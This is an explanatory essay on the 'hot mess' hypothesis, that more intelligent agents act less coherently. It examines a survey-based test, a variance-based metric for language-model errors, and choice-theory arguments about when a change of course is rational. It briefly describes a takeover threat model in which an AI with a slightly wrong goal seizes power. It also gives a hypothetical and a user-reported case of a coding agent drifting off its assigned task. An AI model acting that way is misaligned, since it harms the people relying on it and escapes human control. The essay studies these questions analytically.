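# Do measures of AI incoherence mistake responses to reasons for noise?

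## What is the claim that smarter systems behave less coherently, and what is in doubt?

The hot mess hypothesis, which the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, is that "the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be." Coherence here is the degree to which an agent's behaviour fits a consistent set of aims. He meant the hypothesis to cover animals, people and organisations as well as AI models. Researchers have tested it with a survey and with a calculation on the errors of language models. Both tests face the same difficulty, which is that an agent that changes course at random can look, from outside, just like one that changes course because it has learned something.

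### The hypothesis and the view it opposes

Sohl-Dickstein was questioning an assumption in a well-known argument about dangerous AI. According to this argument, developers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest humans, and then far more intelligent ones. These machines will be extremely effective at reaching whatever goal their training gave them. If that goal differs even slightly from what humans want, the outcome will be disaster, because seizing power helps with almost any goal. In the stock example, a company tells an AI to maximise paperclip production, and the AI overthrows governments to make room for factories. To do this, the machine would have to outthink people and also stick to one goal far more consistently than any person or institution does. Sohl-Dickstein calls this consistency supercoherence, and he doubts that it comes with intelligence.

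Some of his doubt comes from humans, who seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet yet pursue conflicting goals, change their goals and sabotage themselves. Some comes from language models. When they misbehave, he writes, they do something ill-conceived that depends on small details of the prompt's phrasing, the sampling method and the random seed, and they are almost never pursuing a clear rival goal. He also argues that pursuing only one goal is a very strong constraint on any system, and that it should get harder to satisfy as systems grow more complex.

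In a mathematical version of that last argument, *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) says that systems that optimise a fixed goal have measure zero among all systems whose state evolves step by step, which means roughly that a system picked at random would never be one. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that developers do not pick systems at random. One of the paper's authors accepted this and said it was the point, since nearly every useful property takes hard work to instil. That seems right, but it means the argument shows little by itself. Developers do work hard to make models useful, and whether this also makes them consistent is an empirical question.

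There are also reasons for the opposing view. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the standard case before criticising it. The first step in that case is that any superhuman AI is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it unintentionally, and "coherence arguments" may push a system that is somewhat goal-directed to become more so. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates how that push might work with an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than $5 would have bought. If the program prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and so do its makers.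 Grace thinks this pressure would on average make systems more goal-directed, but she does not claim to know how strong it is, and she notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

The answer matters for AI risk because the two kinds of failure need different defences. A very capable system with one wrong goal might cooperate until that goal conflicted with human interests. An incoherent system would cause something more like industrial accidents, and people would see it fail at every stage of development.

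An incoherent agent can still be effective, though. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction halves, the agent becomes less coherent but five times as effective.

### Two ways to measure coherence

There is no agreed measure of coherence, so Sohl-Dickstein asked scientists to judge it. One group ranked a list of animals, well-known humans, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, a separate group ranked the same list by coherence, and he compared the average ranks. The coherence rankings therefore reflect what the raters already knew or believed about how each entity generally behaves. The raters did not observe any of the entities as part of the task.

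Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the judges with a calculation. They asked one fixed model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias and variance. Bias comes from the distance between the model's average output and the target, and variance comes from the spread of the outputs around that average. On a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the same wrong option every time has bias but no variance, while a model that scatters its picks among the options has high variance. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 to 1 and describes the makeup of a model's errors rather than their number. The calculation needs a target, such as a correct answer or a set of tests that working code should pass.

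The paper at first called this quantity simply "incoherence". The LessWrong post objected that the paper switched between the technical and ordinary senses of the word, and one of the paper's authors replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The dispute is about more than wording, because Sohl-Dickstein had already restated his hypothesis, in a 2023 footnote, as a prediction that variance would outweigh bias. He took high variance to mean doing random things in pursuit of no consistent goal. Whether it does mean that depends on where the variance comes from.

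### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program then picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. This random picking is called sampling. The random seed is the number used to start the random picks, and changing it usually changes which tokens are picked.

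Small differences between attempts grow as an agent writes. Suppose an agent has written "I will start with the" and the model gives "tax" a probability of 60 per cent and "currency" 35 per cent. Over many attempts from that point, about six in ten would start with the tax code, and in each attempt everything the agent wrote afterwards would build on the word it happened to get.

A run is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final answer or action. The context is the information the agent has during the run, including any examples in the prompt and any results its tools return. Hägele and colleagues use a new seed for each run. On two of their benchmarks, GPQA (science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge), they also draw a new random set of worked examples for the prompt each time, so the context differs between runs of the same question.

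At a setting called temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same answer. In practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to arithmetic. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size changes with traffic, and this can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change which token the program picks when two are almost equally probable.

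Gond, Kamath and colleagues give much the same account in *LLM-42*, and add that the simple fix, turning off this flexible batching, severely slows the service. So a user who sends the same prompt twice may get two different answers because the server was busier one time than the other, which has nothing to do with the question.

### One change of course, four causes

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run tests and edit code. Suppose a developer asks one to find out why an online shop's checkout page shows wrong totals. The agent starts to repair the function that calculates tax, but halfway through it drops that repair and begins to rewrite the code that converts currencies. Four different sequences of events could have led to the switch.

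(a) The agent went that way because of random sampling. It had learned nothing new, and if the developer restarted it from the same point with the same context, many of the new runs would continue with the tax function. This is noise, meaning variation in behaviour that remains when the input and everything else that should matter stay fixed.

(b) The developer worded the prompt differently. With "fix the checkout totals" the agent consistently keeps to the tax function, and with "the checkout totals need fixing" it consistently switches to the currency code, though the two prompts mean the same thing. This is arbitrary sensitivity, a repeatable response to a difference that should not matter. Sohl-Dickstein's remark about language models mentions phrasing and random seed together, and both are faults, but they need different remedies. Taking a vote among many runs would largely fix (a) if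 most runs favoured the better repair, but it would not fix (b), because every run with the second wording makes the same switch.

The terminology is not settled. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a test of whether language models' probability judgements fit together, puts some of its questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that...". It separates the spread in answers across wordings, which it calls "rewording noise", from inconsistency that persists under every wording. But if a model always gives the same answer to a given wording, none of that spread is due to chance. An experimenter has to repeat each wording several times to find out how much of the spread comes from chance and how much from the change in wording.

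(c) The agent ran a failing test, and the log showed that the tax was right and the fault lay in an exchange rate that was a week out of date. This is reasons-driven change, which is a change of belief or action caused by a consideration that bears on what the agent should believe or do. The log gave the agent a reason to respond differently that it didn't have before. A good programmer would make the same switch, and an agent that kept repairing the tax function after reading the log would behave more consistently but do a worse job.

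(d) The agent now pursues a different aim, which is called goal shift. It came across untidy code in the currency module and is cleaning it up, and it is no longer trying to get the totals right. In (c), the agent is still trying to get the totals right and has found a better way to do it.

Goal shift is probably the hardest of the four to identify from behaviour, because a lapse can easily look like a new goal. Another LessWrong post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, describes something close to (d) from its author's daily work. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives the description of a feature and much later in the session starts building something that does not solve the problem. To an onlooker, its goal seems to have changed. The author thinks the goal is the same, but the original description has lost its influence as intermediate requirements have accumulated.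 If so, repeating the description just before the decision should put the agent back on course. This is one user's experience and proposed explanation, and the post does not test the remedy.

The causes can also mix within one run. The agent may happen to open a certain file first and find a good reason there to change its plan.

A record of the edits would look the same in all four cases. Grace illustrates this kind of difficulty with two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is there because they are enjoying themselves, and the second because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The difference will probably show later, when the second couple settles the quarrel and drives off.

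Sohl-Dickstein recognized that his own survey was open to this sort of mistake. He wrote that well-motivated actions would seem incoherent to people who do not understand them, and that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but do more things that humans cannot make sense of. Error-incoherence avoids a rater's blind spots because it is calculated from a model's output in each run and that output's distance from the target, but the formula does not include the reason for the output. Which of the four cases does each measure count as incoherence?

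## When is a change of course a rational response and when is it incoherence?

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about when a change in a person's choices is a fault. Their arguments are relevant to AI models too, because anyone who scores an agent for coherence has to decide which changes of course count against it.

### Changing a plan with and without new information

On Monday, a student plans to spend Friday evening revising for an exam on Saturday. On Friday morning the university cancels the exam, and she goes to a party instead. Her aims have not changed, and the news gave her a reason to drop the plan.

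Now suppose the exam goes ahead. She knew on Monday how good the party would be and how much the exam mattered, and she has learned nothing since. On Friday she goes to the party anyway. Economists call it dynamic inconsistency when an agent makes a plan, receives no new information that bears on it, and abandons it when the time comes.

A person's preference can reverse without any randomness. Suppose a man values a future sum of money at the sum divided by one plus the number of days he must wait, which is a steep version of a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. He can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. To him the $100 is now worth 100/31, about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, about 3.44, so he plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 is available at once and is worth 100, while the $110 is a day away and is worth 110/2, or 55, so he takes the $100. A man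 who reduced the value by 5 per cent for each day of waiting would not reverse his choice. He would always value $110 a day later the same as $104.50 a day earlier, so he would always prefer it to the $100.

The first man's reversal is predictable. An experimenter who offered him either choice a hundred times, always the same length of time before the payment, would see no variation. The inconsistency appears only when the experimenter compares his answers on the two dates. So an agent can be inconsistent without being noisy, and a test for noise would miss the inconsistency.

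He might defend himself by saying that $100 today is a different thing from $100 in a month, and that he likes to have money right away. The main difficulty is deciding whether to accept this sort of defence, and it arises even in choices that don't involve time.

### The last apple

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) asked whether anyone can judge if a set of choices is consistent by looking only at the choices. In his best-known example, a dinner guest takes an apple from the fruit basket when two are left, but takes nothing when only one is left, because it would be rude to take the last one.

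Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set the example out formally. Let x be taking nothing, y taking a certain apple, and z taking another apple. Write C(S) for whatever the guest chooses from a set of options S. Then:

C({x, y}) = {x}

C({x, y, z}) = {y}

These choices break several standard conditions. The simplest is contraction consistency (Sen's condition α), which requires an agent who chooses an option from a set to choose it also from any smaller set that contains it. In symbols, if S is part of T, and y is in both S and C(T), then y must be in C(S). Here T is {x, y, z} and S is {x, y}, and the guest chooses y from T but x from S. No single ranking of the three options could produce both choices, because the choice from S requires taking nothing to rank above taking the apple, while the choice from T requires taking the apple to rank at least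 as high as taking nothing.

But nobody at the table would think she was confused. She wants an apple and does not want to be rude, and both of her choices fit those two wishes. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

In another of his examples, the set of options carries information. A distant acquaintance invites a woman to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. When the acquaintance then offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, so an extra option has again reversed a choice between the original two. Bossert and Suzumura explain the reversal by separating what she chooses from what may follow. Her ranking, from best to worst, is tea in a house without cocaine, staying at home, tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine. At first, accepting tea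 might lead to either kind of house, and she thinks the risk worth taking. From the second offer she learns which kind of house it is, so tea now falls below staying at home. She is like the student who hears that the exam is off, except that she gets her information from the options she is offered. The guest in the apple example learns nothing about the apple when a second one appears, but the second apple changes whether taking the first would be rude.

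*Le comportement et le concept de choix* (2013) separates two claims in Sen's conclusion. It questions the negative claim, that no formal condition of consistency is compelling without exception, but finds stronger support for the positive claim, that such a condition is compelling only under some assumptions about preference. The positive claim is the one that matters for measurement, because an observer who has only a record of choices does not yet have those assumptions.

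Bossert and Suzumura try to keep the formal conditions and add the norm to them. They list each option that the norm forbids, together with the set of options from which the agent may not choose it. For the apple guest, the list has one entry, which forbids y when the options are x and y. They then ask whether she picks the best of the options that the norm allows, and she does. But they allow almost anything on the list, and they do not claim that every list is a good one. An observer could therefore take any erratic set of choices and draw up a norm that forbids, in each situation, everything except what the agent chose, so that every agent would pass. The method works only if the observer has grounds for the norm besides the choices it is supposed to explain.

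### Describing the options more finely

A simpler defense of the apple guest is that she never faced the same options twice. Taking the last apple (y₁) is a different option from taking one of two apples (y₂). She prefers y₂ to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to y₁. On this description, she does not violate contraction consistency, because y₂, which she chose from the larger set, is not in the smaller one.

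The philosopher John Broome examined this kind of defence in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. In the example, Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences run in a circle, which breaks transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Maurice replies that there are two ways of staying at home, because doing so makes him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these count as separate options, his preferences no longer run in a circle. From best to worst, he ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, going mountaineering, and staying at home instead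 of going mountaineering.

This may be a fair account of what Maurice cares about, but anyone can defend their choices by redescribing the options. *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives a general method, which is to rename every option as a pair of the option and the situation in which it is available, so that "an apple" becomes "an apple from this basket at this dinner". Each renamed option then occurs in exactly one situation, so no two choices involve the same options and none can conflict. The student could use this method ("a party, seen from Friday"), and so could someone who chose by rolling dice. If any difference can be used to redescribe the options, no behaviour is ever inconsistent, which Mamou calls the emptiness problem.

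Broome replies that some differences cannot justify a preference, and he suggests two rules for applying this idea. One rule treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other lets people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference makes a preference rational. Either rule would stop people from escaping a charge of inconsistency by pointing to a trivial difference.

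The reply works well in easy cases. Dietrich and List give whether a yoghurt's label has an even number of letters as an example of a plainly irrelevant property. A shopper with circular preferences among yoghurts could not excuse them by counting letters, whereas the apple guest can cite a reasonable wish to avoid being rude.

It also gives a sensible result for an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1981), which Mamou discusses. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme under which "200 people will be saved" to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the sure programme is described as one under which "400 people will die", most prefer the gamble, although the numbers are the same. Mamou points out that these preferences are inconsistent under Broome's rules only if being saved and not dying are the same outcome. If some people took "200 will be saved" to mean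 that at least 200 would be, they had a reason to answer the two versions differently.

Maurice's case is harder. Mamou takes Broome's first rule to imply that the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome, which would make Maurice irrational. But many sensible people do not want to look like cowards. If a wish not to seem rude excuses the apple guest, it is not obvious why a wish not to seem timid would not excuse Maurice. Broome's rules do not settle which motives are good enough, because they apply only after somebody has decided what makes a preference rational.

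James Dreier, another philosopher whom Mamou discusses, thinks Broome's approach is too strict and would judge Maurice's preferences by what Maurice himself cares about. They are rational if he really cares about what it means to turn down the mountains, but irrational if he simply hadn't noticed that they are circular. Dreier's test is to have Maurice imagine an impossible choice between mountaineering and staying at home as it is when Rome is the alternative. Maurice passes if he prefers to stay at home.

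Mamou objects to Dreier's test with the example of a woman called Mauricette. She makes the same three choices as Maurice, but her feelings about staying at home have nothing to do with the mountains. She loves skiing, likes Rome even more, and gets homesick in Rome only if she knows that she could have stayed at home. Nothing suggests that she would give up skiing to stay at home, so she seems to fail the test, though her reasons look about as good as Maurice's. Mamou adds that someone else might pass the test for reasons unrelated to why their preferences are circular. Both objections are a problem for the test, but less of a problem for the idea behind it, that a difference is relevant if the agent cares about it.

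Broome and Dreier therefore disagree about whose standard should apply. A person who sincerely cared about the number of letters on a yoghurt label would still be irrational by Broome's standard, and odd but consistent by Dreier's. An observer has to judge which concerns are reasonable if he adopts Broome's standard, or find out what the agent cares about if he adopts Dreier's.

Broome meant his argument to attack what Mamou calls moderate Humeanism, the view that people may prefer anything they like as long as their preferences fit together. Broome argued that the view is unstable. The demand that preferences fit together rules nothing out until someone says which differences cannot justify a preference, and anyone who says that is telling people what they may prefer. Mamou thinks the view survives because decision theory starts only once there is a description of the problem that includes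 everything the agent cares about, and choosing that description is a job for a separate theory. He also points out that Maurice cannot claim that the coarse and fine descriptions are both complete in this way, because at most one of them is.

Researchers who want to measure an agent's coherence while staying neutral about its aims are in much the same position as the moderate Humean. Even if Mamou is right, they cannot test the agent for consistency until someone has decided how to describe its options.

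### Which properties of an option move the agent

Mamou also summarises the philosopher Philip Pettit's suggestion that people respond to the properties of their options and not to the options as wholes. For example, a man may want to go to the cinema tonight because he likes films, and also not want to because his mother hoped to see him. Dietrich and List have built a formal model of choice on a similar idea.

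In Dietrich and List's model, every option has many properties, but only some of them matter to the agent in a given context. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low-fat and fruit-flavoured but not how the dairy made it. Dietrich and List write M(K) for the set of properties that matter in context K. The agent sees each option as the bundle of its properties that are in M(K), and chooses the option whose bundle comes highest in a fixed ranking of bundles.

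Context can affect choices in two ways. First, it can change which properties an option has. An apple may be the last one in one basket but not in another, so someone who always cares about manners will treat it differently in each case. Dietrich and List call this context-relatedness. Second, context can change M(K) itself, so that the agent cares about different things in different contexts. They call this context-variance, and they think it often explains framing effects such as the one in the disease experiment.

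They illustrate the model with four guests choosing fruit. Bonnie always takes the largest. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of any kind if she can, and otherwise prefers a larger one. Coco does not care which fruit he gets unless he smells chocolate, which makes him hungry, so he wants the largest. William chooses like Pauline unless he smells chocolate, in which case he chooses like Bonnie. The table applies their rules to two baskets.

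| Guest | Two small apples and one big banana | The same, plus one small chocolate-covered pear | Do the guest's concerns change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Banana | Banana | No |
| Pauline | An apple | An apple | No |
| Coco | Any of them | Banana | Yes |
| William | An apple | Banana | Yes |

William breaks contraction consistency because he takes the banana when the pear is in the basket but not when it is gone. Pauline also breaks it, with different baskets. If there is only one small apple and one big banana, each is the last of its kind, so neither choice is polite and she takes the banana. If there is a second small apple, she takes an apple. A test that looked only for violations would not distinguish the two guests. In the model, Pauline's concerns stay the same throughout, while William stops caring about manners when he smells chocolate. This matches the ordinary view that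 she is responding to a reason and he is having a lapse.

Dietrich and List say explicitly that context-variance is not always a failing and that context-relatedness is not always a sign of sophistication. For example, a hotel guest who thinks about fire exits only when she smells smoke has concerns that vary with the context, and there is nothing wrong with that.

Dietrich and List prove that for any agent whose concerns change with the context, there is another possible agent whose concerns never change and who makes exactly the same choices. William could have one fixed principle, which is to be polite unless chocolate is on offer. This sounds contrived, but it fits every choice he makes. We therefore can't tell, even from a complete record of his choices, whether he suffers lapses or follows a strange rule.

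The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related difficulty. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. An observer could predict her choices just as well by assuming that she cares only about the colour of the cup, even though colour is not one of her reasons.

Dietrich and List suggest several kinds of further evidence. Observers can ask the agent, though Dietrich and List think people probably know what they care about better than what made them start caring about it. Observers can prefer the simpler explanation, which counts against William's strange rule. They can also try new situations, where explanations that fit the same past choices may predict different ones. For Schwarz's drinker, someone could serve the tea in a red cup. For William, observers could repeat the offer when his nose is blocked.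 If the smell of chocolate causes his lapses, he should stay polite, but if he is following a rule about what is on offer, he should still take the banana.

All of this requires the observer to start with a list of properties that might matter. Dietrich and List compare drawing up this list to choosing the variables for a statistical analysis. If the list has a separate property for every option in every situation, their model can explain any behaviour, and the emptiness problem returns. They therefore exclude properties that could not plausibly make a psychological difference. This standard is closer to Dreier's than to Broome's, because it concerns what might move the agent and leaves open whether it ought to.

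### Recognising a reason and acting on it

An agent may also see a reason to change course and carry on regardless. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to choose and act on them. Their account of moral responsibility sets a stricter requirement for receptivity than for reactivity. A responsible agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that other people can understand. Someone who thinks $50 is too much for a sandwich but sees nothing wrong with $60 does not meet this requirement. The agent is reactive enough if there is at least one possible situation in which they would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

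Critics have found that last requirement too weak. Alfred Mele imagined a man with agoraphobia who would not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding, but would leave if it caught fire. He can react to one reason, but it does not seem to follow that he can react to others. Similarly, if a tester sees an agent change course for a good reason once, that is weak evidence that the agent generally does so.

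The distinction also shows a gap in Dietrich and List's model, which doesn't distinguish forgetting a reason from remembering it and failing to act on it. In their story, William forgets about politeness when he smells chocolate. But he might remember it, think "I really shouldn't", and take the banana anyway. The model includes only properties that move the agent, so it represents both cases the same way. Yet a reminder would probably help William if he had forgotten, and do little if he hadn't.

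An agent can fail in the same way by not changing course. The coding agent with the faulty checkout page might note in its written reasoning that the log rules out the tax function as the cause, but keep trying to repair that function. A judge has to know that the log contained a reason to stop in order to notice the failure.

### What a measure of coherence has to assume

Any measure of coherence that compares what an agent does on different occasions has to treat some occasions as alike. If the occasions differ in a way that gives the agent a reason to act differently, a change in behaviour is not a fault, though failing to change sometimes is. Behaviour alone doesn't show which differences give the agent such a reason. The apple guest would make the same choices if larger baskets merely confused her, and William would make the same choices if he were a man of principle. The measure's designer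 therefore has to supply a standard for which differences are relevant.

Repeating exactly the same question removes much of this difficulty. If nothing differs between two attempts, the agent has no reason to answer differently, and a finer description can't distinguish them. But two attempts that begin alike can still turn up different evidence along the way. Variation is not always inconsistent either. In choice theory, C(S) may contain several options, which means that the agent regards them as equally good. If the dinner guest likes both apples equally, she can take one on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday without breaking any condition.

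A standard of relevance need not be arbitrary. When an agent has a definite task, a difference is relevant if it affects how to do the task well. For the coding agent, the out-of-date exchange rate is relevant and a synonym in the prompt is not, and few people would dispute either judgement. Researchers can write down such judgements before they look at any behaviour, so that they can't excuse or condemn an agent after the fact. If another researcher would judge relevance differently, readers can then see that the disagreement isn't about the data.

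Coherence is harder to judge when aims are less definite. People and companies have many aims, some of which conflict, and a crow has no written instructions. To judge how coherent a crow is, we have to guess what it is trying to do, and then which features of its surroundings matter for doing it.

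## What were people judging when they ranked entities by coherence?

In 2023 six scientists made guesses of this kind about 60 entities, including an ant, an oak tree, the US Congress and the language model GPT-3. They were the coherence raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey to test his hot mess hypothesis. Their rankings fitted the hypothesis, but it is much less clear what the raters had in mind.

### How the survey worked

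Sohl-Dickstein relied on people's judgements because the argument about dangerous AI uses the same loose concepts. He recruited 14 people he knew. All had or were working towards a PhD, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

Four of them wrote the lists. One listed well-known machine-learning models of varied capability, another listed varied non-human organisms, a third listed well-known humans of varied intelligence, and the fourth listed varied institutions, such as companies and governments. The person listing humans was reluctant to name anyone widely thought stupid, so that list ran from about average intelligence upwards.

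Five people then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six sorted them by coherence. One of the five who sorted by intelligence had also listed the organisms. Hägele and colleagues count that person once for each role, so they give the number of subjects as 15.

The intelligence raters had to answer the question "How intelligent is this entity?" Sohl-Dickstein told them that he meant capability and not competence, and that they should try to ignore how effectively the entity used its intelligence. He put the coherence question in three ways, hoping to make it less ambiguous:

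- how well they could explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function"
- how well its behaviour matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"
- how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"

For machine-learning models, they were to consider behaviour on tasks after training.

He took several precautions against bias. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, and he had other people choose the entities so that he couldn't pick ones that supported it. Each rater started from a different random order. Nobody ranked both qualities, so no rater could adjust one ranking to fit a theory about the other. He also promised not to publish the names of the humans, to encourage honest rankings.

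He averaged the rankings, so an entity that five raters placed 9th, 10th, 12th, 14th and 20th would have an average rank of 13. He then plotted each entity's average rank for intelligence against its average rank for coherence, in separate charts for living creatures (including humans), organisations and machine-learning models. In all three charts, the entities that one group of raters thought more intelligent tended to be those that the other group thought less coherent.

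A chart of all 60 entities together is harder to read because the categories do not line up, although each still slopes the same way. At the same judged intelligence, the raters considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may be the reason, since it tends to preserve extra intelligence only in creatures that use it to survive and breed. But he warns that the raters may not have known how to compare such different things. At least one rated every organisation as more intelligent than any individual human, because organisations are made of humans and the rater had no other way to compare them. There may be no right way to rank such different things. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), which surveyed researchers about what counts as intelligent, cites Frans de Waal for the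 view that different kinds of cognition can exist without forming a hierarchy.

Sohl-Dickstein says the pattern also holds among humans, but his post has no separate chart for them. In the LessWrong discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter who looked at the humans separately thought they gave the hypothesis little support. If that's right, some of the slope for living creatures may come from the gap between humans and other creatures. But the humans covered a narrow range of intelligence, so a real trend among them would have been hard to see.

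### The raters disagreed about coherence

Sohl-Dickstein also compared the rankings of every pair of raters who had judged the same quality. Raters ranked intelligence fairly similarly, even across different kinds of entity, but their coherence rankings often differed widely. He took this as a reason to be suspicious of what the coherence question had measured.

Raters can agree on a ranking that isn't sensible. According to the commenter who checked the humans, only two of the five intelligence raters placed GPT-3 above an oak tree.

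Disagreement among the six coherence raters doesn't explain the result either. If they had ranked the entities at random, the average ranks would have bunched towards the middle, and there would probably have been no trend. Sohl-Dickstein reports a trend larger than the error bars, so at least some of the raters probably shared a standard by which cleverer entities did worse. With only six raters this is not certain, and we can't tell from the survey what the standard was, because the wording of the question allowed for more than one.

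### Three questions in one

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent optimises it by always choosing the action with the highest expected number. If the raters had taken this definition literally, it would hardly have helped them rank anything. A single function can cover many aims, and its numbers determine how much of one aim is worth giving up for another. And because of the emptiness problem, every behaviour fits some utility function.

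The people ranking entities probably took the wording less literally. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* suggests the phrases about a utility function and a consistent set of goals make people think of an agent that wants one fairly specific thing. By that standard, a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The phrase about self-undermining behaviour instead concerns whether an agent's parts work against each other.

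A hospital treats patients, trains doctors, does research and tries to stay within its budget. When there is a crash on the motorway, it cancels planned operations and sends the surgeons to the emergency department. A rater looking for a single purpose would rank the hospital low for coherence, because it has several purposes and switches between them. The hospital would rank high if the rater were checking for self-undermining behaviour instead, because cancelling the operations was the right response to the crash and served the hospital's aims.

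A man who wants above all to finish his novel might promise himself every January to write each morning, only to stop by February. The commenter gives this kind of cycle of broken commitments as an example of self-undermining incoherence. Yet the man has one clear goal, so a rater looking for a single purpose might well rank him as more coherent than the hospital.

The six raters had to combine all three phrases into one ranking. If they weighted the phrases differently, they would have disagreed much as they did. Sohl-Dickstein himself thinks different readings of the question are a likely cause of the disagreement.

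Smarter agents can pursue more goals, and more complicated ones, so raters who looked for a single purpose would rank them as less coherent even if none of them ever acted against its own goals. The commenter does not find such a result surprising, and it would give us little reason to expect advanced AI to fail in random ways.

Another commenter on the same post thinks the raters were judging a real property, which is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. In this sense, Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more. A student who learns some theorems from a textbook without connecting them to anything else gets better at mathematics, but her knowledge fits together less well. If the raters meant this, the trend could be genuine.

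It would still be a poor guide to danger. The same commenter remarks that a young civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to a nematode worm than next to humans, however well the worm's few activities fit together. In the 2023 discussion, someone made a similar point about amoebas. People regularly kill them with bleach, often without noticing, and being more coherent than people wouldn't protect the amoebas.

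### Why cleverer entities might look less coherent

If the trend is real in the self-undermining sense, a commenter in the 2023 discussion suggested that it may arise because cleverer agents have more courses of action open to them, which makes choosing well harder. Their best performance would then improve faster than their typical performance. The commenter's example is a person who leaves a window open on a cold day while the heating is on. We see this as disarray in a person. A thermostat that keeps the heating on with the window open wastes just as much heat, but we only think that it can't do any better. The apparent difference in coherence is therefore partly due to how people behave and partly due to our expecting more of them than of a thermostat.

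The other explanations attribute the trend to the raters or to the list. Sohl-Dickstein's caveat about crows and sea anemones was that raters may not understand what cleverer animals are doing. The raters had PhDs and were presumably cleverer than crows, but they could still misjudge a crow if it knew something about its situation that they didn't. For example, someone who doesn't know that a crow has hidden food nearby will see it stop what it's doing and fly away for no apparent reason. The raters almost certainly knew less about the situations of governments and companies than those entities did themselves.

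Raters might also have rewarded behaviour that is simple to predict. A commenter called Unnamed noticed that Sohl-Dickstein had put a thermostat in the "supercoherent" corner of a diagram. A thermostat responds to temperature in a fixed way, which looks like pursuing a goal only in the narrow conditions it was designed for. Another commenter in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* agreed, and imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever even when it is short of water, but it seems coherent because a simple description covers nearly everything it does. A rat's behaviour takes a longer description.

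Someone replied that the lever is an unfair test, because a tree can hardly pull one, and that a fairer test would let the tree control the water by sending sap to a particular branch. This person then looked up a review of attempts to condition plants, found that the positive results had apparently failed to replicate, and guessed that the tree would not learn to use the branch either, so the original point seems to hold. Ants are another example. A misplaced scent trail can reportedly lead an ant to walk in circles. Anyone who knows the simple rule the ant is following can predict this behavior, but it doesn't help the ant.

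Another suggestion is that we judge an entity by what it does in the environments where we expect to find it. Cleverer entities operate in more kinds of environment, so their behaviour is more varied, and we mistake the variety for incoherence. One respondent disputes at length that cleverer entities operate in more kinds of environment. Amoebas live wherever humans do, and also at the bottom of ponds. Ants live in many more places than sloths. Thermostats work in space probes, and ResNet-18, a small, old image classifier, probably runs on more kinds of device than the newer CLIP. The respondent concludes that cleverer entities vary more in their behaviour, not in their environments, and that they put up with the complexity because it gives them power over their surroundings.

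The reply is right about where these things are, but the suggestion was about where raters expect to find them. A rater probably imagines an amoeba eating on a microscope slide, but can remember a famous politician's campaigns, changes of policy and perhaps a divorce. If so, raters drew on far more situations for the politician than for the amoeba, whatever range of situations each actually encounters.

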